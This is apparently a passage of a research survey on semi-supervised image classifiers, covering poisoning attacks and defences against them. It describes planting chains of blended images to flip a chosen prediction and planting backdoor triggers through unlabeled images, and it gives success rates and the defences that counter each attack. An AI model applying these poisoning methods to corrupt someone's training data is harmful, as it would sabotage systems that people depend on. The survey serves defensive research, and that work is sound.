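where a is how often the model violates the penalty's assumption, b is how often the true label violates it although the model satisfies it, and c is how often both satisfy it but the prediction is still wrong. Estimates from five labelled and 50 unlabeled examples per class correlated strongly with the results of full training. For an out-of-class input, though, b and c have no meaning, because it has no true label among the classes.

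### Measuring contamination during training

Test accuracy covers only images from the task's classes, so it doesn't show how the model treats everything else. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, propose four measures that track training itself:

- **Pseudo-label entropy** is the average entropy of the predictions on unlabeled images.
- **Class concentration** is the KL divergence between the average prediction p̄ over a batch of unlabeled images and an even split over the K classes, Σ p̄_c log(K p̄_c). It is zero if the model uses all classes equally.
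- **Semantic drift** compares the average logits of the labelled images in a class with those of the unlabeled images that the model confidently assigns to it, and averages the distance over classes.
- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the labelled and unlabeled losses in the network's last layer.

FixMatch and three other pseudo-label methods, but not virtual adversarial training, were tested on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. When SVHN digits made up half the unlabeled set, FixMatch's accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%, but its class concentration rose from 0.14 to 0.55. Semantic drift barely changed, and gradient alignment stayed near zero with or without the digits. This is discouraging for methods that rely on gradient conflicts to find bad inputs, although measuring one layer and averaging over a batch could miss conflicts from single images.

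The rise in concentration, which Chen and colleagues interpret as hidden degradation, may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model classifies every CIFAR-10 image correctly and puts every digit in the same class. With equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and digits, that class gets 55% of the average prediction and the other nine get 5% each, which gives a concentration of 0.63. The measured 0.55 is compatible with a model that has not degraded on CIFAR-10. It does show that the model tends to put inputs from outside the task in a few classes, which matters if the finished model will receive such inputs.

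The accuracy figures could also hide harm. They are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, while the other measures are averages over the last ten epochs, so a late decline would affect only the other measures. Accuracy also varied by 4 to 6 points between the five runs, so the difference between two average accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points.

The harm from images similar to the task was visible in accuracy alone. When CIFAR-100 images made up half the set, FlexMatch's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.3%, but its class concentration rose only from 0.02 to 0.05. Class concentration thus rose most with the digits and much less with the CIFAR-100 images, which did more damage.

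Averages over a batch are also insensitive to small numbers of inputs. If 1% of an otherwise balanced unlabeled set all went to one class, class concentration would rise by only about 0.0004, so a few deliberately planted inputs would barely change it.

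## Unlabeled inputs planted by an attacker

Out-of-class images usually lower accuracy on many test inputs at once, but an attacker may need to change only one prediction. Carlini's 2021 attack can do this by planting images that make up 0.1% of the unlabeled set, or 50 images for CIFAR-10. It exploits the process that makes semi-supervised learning work, in which a few correct labels spread to similar unlabeled inputs.

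### How a chain of images carries a wrong label

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a cat as a dog. Adding the cat picture to the unlabeled set isn't enough, because the model will probably give it the pseudo-label "cat". So the attacker takes a dog picture from the labeled set and plants a series of images that change gradually from the dog to the cat. In the simplest version, each image blends the two pictures' pixel values. With 50 blends, neighboring images differ on average by about 2% of the difference between the two originals.

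The model first learns to classify the labelled dog. The nearest blend looks almost identical, so the model gives it the same prediction, and once that prediction is confident, training treats "dog" as the blend's label. This makes the model more confident that the next blend is also a dog, and the process repeats until the model classifies the cat as a dog. In one FixMatch run, the model classified the labelled end of the chain correctly after about ten epochs and misclassified the target around epoch 80.

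A gap in the chain of images can stop the label from spreading to the target. When Carlini placed too few images close to the target, the label typically spread only about nine tenths of the way.

Under the separation premise of the expansion argument, the true class changes within a distance r for only a small share s of inputs. If neighbouring blends are closer together than r, the chain undermines this premise by joining two classes that were apart. The theorem still holds, because so few images barely change s. In the earlier example, with 10% of pseudo-labels wrong and c = 6, the bound on the error is 4% + 2.4s, so raising s by 0.1 percentage points raises the bound by only 0.24 points. But the theorem limits the average error, so it doesn't protect a particular image that an attacker has chosen.

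### How often the attack worked

Carlini tried the attack eight times in each setting, with randomly chosen pairs of source and target images. The models trained with 40 labeled images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1,000 on STL-10. The table gives the number of attempts, out of eight, in which the model gave the target image the label the attacker wanted.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
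| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The average success rate was 67% with 0.1% of the unlabeled data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Clean accuracy did not change.

Eight attempts are too few to measure any single rate well. Five successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%. The averages over 64 attempts are also less certain than they would be if the attempts were independent, because the attempts reuse the same image pairs. The samples are small partly because a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics processor.

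A larger experiment trained 1,600 FixMatch models, one for each combination of 40 source and 40 target images. To save time, Carlini halved the unlabeled set and cut the number of epochs to a quarter. The attack succeeded 51% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% when the attacker wanted the class "horse" to 85% for classes such as "bird" and "cat". The models almost never gave some target images the wrong label, and Carlini found no explanation.

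The basic attack requires the attacker to know at least one labelled training image. Without that knowledge, the attack gave the target the chosen label in half of 48 attempts with 1% of the data poisoned. In the other half, the target got a different wrong label.

A person looking through the unlabeled set might also notice the blended pictures, so Carlini tried an image generator that produces more natural intermediate pictures. This version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts, again with 1% of the set poisoned.

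### Why more accurate methods were easier to poison

Carlini attacked semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, poisoning 0.2% of the unlabeled data. The attack rarely succeeded against virtual adversarial training or three other older methods (Mean Teacher, the Π-model and plain pseudo-labels), but it succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch.

Virtual adversarial training was hard to poison, but this is poor evidence that its penalty protects a model. The older methods were only about 60% accurate, and a model that fails to spread the label "dog" from labelled dogs to other dogs is also unlikely to spread it along a chain of planted inputs. Plain pseudo-labelling was also hard to poison, and it has no consistency penalty.

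To test whether accuracy was the cause, Carlini trained the three newer methods for fewer steps on a slightly smaller network, which held their accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The methods became harder to poison, and across all the models, vulnerability rose with accuracy. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more information from the unlabeled data, including the planted examples.

The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of accuracy, because the wrong label needs time to spread along the chain. Shorter training could stop it partway even if accuracy had no effect. The 1,600-model experiment also used shorter training, and Carlini attributes its lower success rate to that.

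Carlini also warns that the attack may suit the newer methods better, because most of the development work used them, but thinks this is unlikely for such a simple attack.

The relation between accuracy and vulnerability also holds only when comparing different methods. Giving the same method more labels makes it more accurate but often harder to poison, because it has to infer less from the unlabeled data. As the number of CIFAR-10 labels rose from 40 to 4,000, the share of attacks that succeeded against MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight. The share against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight throughout.

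A fairer test of virtual adversarial training would use 4,000 labels, since Oliver and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 86% with that many. If the attack still failed in that test while succeeding against FixMatch, low accuracy would be a much weaker explanation for the failure. Carlini doesn't report such a test.

### Backdoors planted through unlabeled images

A chain changes one prediction, but a backdoor can make the model assign the attacker's chosen class to almost any test input that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In supervised learning, the attacker can put the trigger on assorted training images and label them all "horse". An attacker who controls only unlabeled images has to get the model to assign them that label.

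DeHiB, an attack from 2021, tries to plant a backdoor through unlabeled images using adversarial perturbations. It perturbs images from many classes so that a separate model classifies them as horses, then adds the trigger. If the victim's model also misclassifies them as horses, it gives them all the pseudo-label "horse" and learns to associate the trigger with that class.

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr found in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) that DeHiB mostly fails. They poisoned 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data and measured how often the model assigned test images from other classes to the attacker's chosen class when the images carried the trigger. Across five semi-supervised methods, this attack success rate was 11% to 36% when the attacker had the victim's labelled images and about 1% otherwise.

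Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the perturbations are too delicate to survive the random alterations used in training. The planted images then get pseudo-labels from several classes, so the trigger doesn't predict any one of them. They attribute this mainly to strong augmentation. But FixMatch takes its pseudo-labels from weakly altered copies, so flips and small shifts must already partly disrupt the perturbations, as they observed with a similar attack.

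*Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) reports another obstacle for the attacker, which is that the model gradually reassigned planted images from other classes to their correct classes during training. The expansion argument predicts this kind of correction when a mislabelled image has many correctly labelled neighbours.

In the attack that succeeded, Shejwalkar and colleagues planted pictures that really belonged to the chosen class, such as horses, and added the same faint pattern to each. The model gives these pictures correct pseudo-labels and then trains on them. It comes to rely on the pattern because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of horses. The pattern repeats across the whole image, so part of it remains when augmentation crops or hides the rest.

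With at most 0.2% of the training data poisoned, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, and between 50% and 57% of the time in the other four. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. Success tended to be lower when the model was less accurate on the chosen class, which fits Carlini's finding, but the rate was also only about 65% for two CIFAR-10 classes that FixMatch recognised well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes were so easy to learn that the model relied little on the pattern.

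Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined how much an attacker can gain by making the planted images harder to recognise. They planted 500 CIFAR-10 images from the chosen class, with a trigger in all four corners, and trained FixMatch with 250 labels. With no other change to the images, the attack's success rate averaged 73.7% but varied greatly between classes. Adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 raised the average to 93.6%, because the model relied more on the trigger when the animal or vehicle was unclear.

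The attack failed at a perturbation size of 32/255. The model could no longer reliably recognize the class of the perturbed images, so their pseudo-labels were spread over many classes and the trigger did not help predict them. In supervised learning, where the labels are fixed, larger perturbations kept making the same attack stronger. The need to obtain pseudo-labels therefore limits how large the attacker's perturbations can be, but moderate ones still work.

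### Whether a stronger smoothness penalty would help

A simple count shows how the penalty's weight and radius might affect the chain attack. Suppose the penalty is the number of pairs of inputs that lie within the radius of each other and get different classes. The target, a picture of a cat, has *a* planted images within the radius, all of which the model already classifies as dogs, and *b* natural pictures of cats, which it classifies correctly. Classifying the target as a cat then adds *a* to the penalty, and classifying it as a dog adds *b*, so the penalty favors the wrong label if *a* is larger than *b*.

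Raising the penalty's weight multiplies both penalty values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. It could even help the attacker by reducing the relative weight of the labelled loss, which the attacker hasn't tampered with.

Raising the radius changes a and b themselves, and its effect differs between the premises of the expansion argument:

- **Expansion:** more natural cats come within reach of the target, so b rises. This helps the defender.
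- **Separation:** more planted images come within reach too, and the attacker can bridge the gap between the classes with fewer of them. In a chain of 50 evenly spaced images, a radius of one tenth of the chain's length takes in four planted neighbours of the target.
- **Decent pseudo-labels:** the radius does nothing to correct a wrong label that the model already predicts, because the penalty uses that prediction as its target.

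Expansion may help little with photographs, because pixel distance is a poor guide to class. A radius large enough to reach from one photo of a cat to another may also reach a real photo of a dog.

Fixing the pseudo-labels before training seems a more promising defense against chains of blended inputs than changing the penalty. Robust self-training and the fixed-target version of Uesato and colleagues' method already do this, so a wrong label can't spread from one blend to the next. It wouldn't stop Shejwalkar and colleagues' backdoor, which works best when the pseudo-labels are correct.

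A smoothness penalty should in principle discourage backdoors. If a trigger is smaller than the penalty's radius, a backdoored model changes its prediction within that radius of almost every clean image, which the penalty penalizes. However, the successful triggers on CIFAR-10 changed pixel values by up to 20 or 30 out of 255, while robust training usually covers changes of only up to 8. An attacker could also use a stronger trigger, since nobody inspects the unlabeled images closely.

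These arguments remain untested. No one seems to have measured how often poisoning succeeds as the weight or radius of a consistency penalty varies, or to have tested adversarially trained semi-supervised models against planted images.

In the closest experiment, *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) replaced FixMatch's consistency loss, which matters most to the backdoor early in training, with a complementary loss that teaches the model which classes an image does not belong to. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the repeated-pattern backdoor from 93.8% to 1.2%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 86.4%.

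The result suggests that FixMatch's loss helps install the backdoor. But the replacement also removed the confident pseudo-labels, and the lower accuracy could have made the model harder to poison. Since FixMatch alters images at random, the experiment does not directly test penalties that search for the worst change.

Shejwalkar and colleagues trained supervised CIFAR-10 models with and without strong augmentation. Augmentation reduced the success rate of a trigger made of small squares from 83.4% to zero, but it reduced the success rate of the repeated pattern only from 99.8% to 88.9%. Training a model to be stable under random changes therefore seems to protect it mainly against triggers that those changes destroy.

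Connor and Emanuele compared FixMatch with UDA, which uses the whole predicted distribution as its target. In one preliminary test, their attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against FixMatch and 59.5% against UDA, although UDA was more accurate on clean images. This is an exception to the link between higher accuracy and greater vulnerability, and it suggests that softer targets might help. But *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks using the repeated pattern had a success rate of about 98% against both methods on CIFAR-10.

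### Detecting a planted chain

Carlini proposes defences that leave the training objective unchanged and instead find suspicious images, which are removed or passed to a person for review. Simple blends are easy to detect because any three of them lie on a straight line in pixel space, and a search for such triples took less than ten minutes. This check does not detect the version of the attack that uses an image generator.

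Clustering is more general. It starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining groups are far enough apart. The planted images are unusually close together, so they end up in one large group, and removing it prevented the attack completely. But the defender has to choose how to measure distance. An attacker could shift the planted images slightly or change their colours, which would increase the pixel distances between them without making them look very different.

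A third defence looks at how the planted images affect each other during training. An ordinary image's prediction depends on many other images, but a planted image's prediction depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain. Let Δ_k(u) be the change in the model's predicted probabilities on image u between epochs k and k + 1. If u influences v, the prediction on v should change in a similar way one epoch later. Apart from a similar term for the final predictions, Carlini measures this with

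$$
d(u,v)=\sum_k\big\|\Delta_k(u)-\Delta_{k+1}(v)\big\|_2^2 ,
$$

which is small when the influence is strong. The score for each image is the average of its five smallest values of d.

In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, ordinary images had an average score of about 0.02, while every planted image scored below 0.0002. The score separated the two groups perfectly in every task where the attack worked. Where the attack failed, the method still found every planted image but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them would do little harm.

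The defence doubles the training time, because the defender must train once to compute the scores and again without the suspicious images. Carlini expects future attacks will probably defeat it. An attacker could try to make the planted images depend on more of the ordinary data, but this might weaken the attack. Carlini found that dividing a fixed number of planted images among several chains always worked worse than using a single chain.

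### Defending against backdoors

Many defences against backdoors try to repair a model after training. Fine-tuning continues training on clean labelled images, and fine-pruning first removes network units that clean images don't activate. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Anti-backdoor learning instead changes the training objective. It looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast and then trains the model to do badly on them.

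Three groups tested these defences with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 against the repeated-pattern backdoor, with 0.2% of the data poisoned. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and its last two rows cover newer defences.

| Defence | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Wang, Geng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.1 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 3.6 | 86.5 |
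| Fine-pruning | 82.6 | 95.0 | 80.6 |
| Neural attention distillation | 64.0 | 3.3 | 59.8 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 89.3 | – | 92.6 |
| UPure | – | 0.0 | – |
| Backdoor Invalidator | – | – | 2.5 |

The results for fine-tuning conflict sharply. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the victim's own labelled images, only 100 in the case of FixMatch. Lee and colleagues gave the older defences extra clean data amounting to 5% of the labelled data. If they meant 5% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, that would be 2,500 images, which could explain part of the difference. But fine-tuning also did little in the experiments of Wang, Geng and colleagues, where the victim had 4,000 labelled images, so the conflict remains unresolved.

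Anti-backdoor learning fails because strong augmentation keeps the loss on planted images about as high as on ordinary ones, so the defence can't tell them apart.

UPure, the defence by Lee and colleagues, changes the unlabeled data but not the training objective. It splits every unlabeled image into coarse and fine patterns, adds noise to the finest ones, and reassembles the image before training. Since the trigger is a fine repeated pattern, the noise disrupts it without much changing what the image shows. The defender needs no extra clean images and doesn't have to know which images the attacker planted.

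With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, UPure reduced the attack's success rate to zero and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. It worked less well with ReMixMatch, a successor of MixMatch. With that method, the attack's success rate was still 29.6% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.6% to 61.8%.

Backdoor Invalidator, from Wang, Geng and colleagues, blurs the images to weaken fine patterns and, in the first stage of training, uses the complementary loss described above. If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9, the label "not a horse" is much more likely to be drawn than "not a bird". In the second stage, the defence blends unlabeled images with labelled ones from various classes, so that the trigger also appears alongside other labels.

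The table shows what each part did on its own against the same attack, with FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

| Parts used | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Blur | 92.6 | 8.9 |
| Complementary loss | 86.4 | 1.2 |
| Blending | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| All three | 93.4 | 2.5 |

Blurring alone removes most of the threat with a small loss of accuracy, so changing the objective may not be worth the effort on this dataset. Wang, Geng and colleagues say in their abstract that the full method doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered FixMatch's accuracy from 71.1% to 65.4% under this attack. They acknowledge the trade-off later in the paper and suspect that the blur also removes useful detail from small images.

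UPure and the blur both depend on the trigger being a fine pattern, and the main tests of both defences used triggers from earlier work. An attacker who knew about the filtering could try a coarser pattern that survives it. Such a pattern might not survive the colour and brightness changes in strong augmentation, but this would need to be tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Connor and Emanuele suggest that defenders could look for abrupt changes in pseudo-labels, which occurred for many planted images in their experiments when the backdoor formed. A defender might remove images whose pseudo-labels change this way, but Connor and Emanuele did not build or test such a defence.

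Attackers now also target models trained without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) plants backdoors in networks that group images by similarity, by poisoning a small number of training images.
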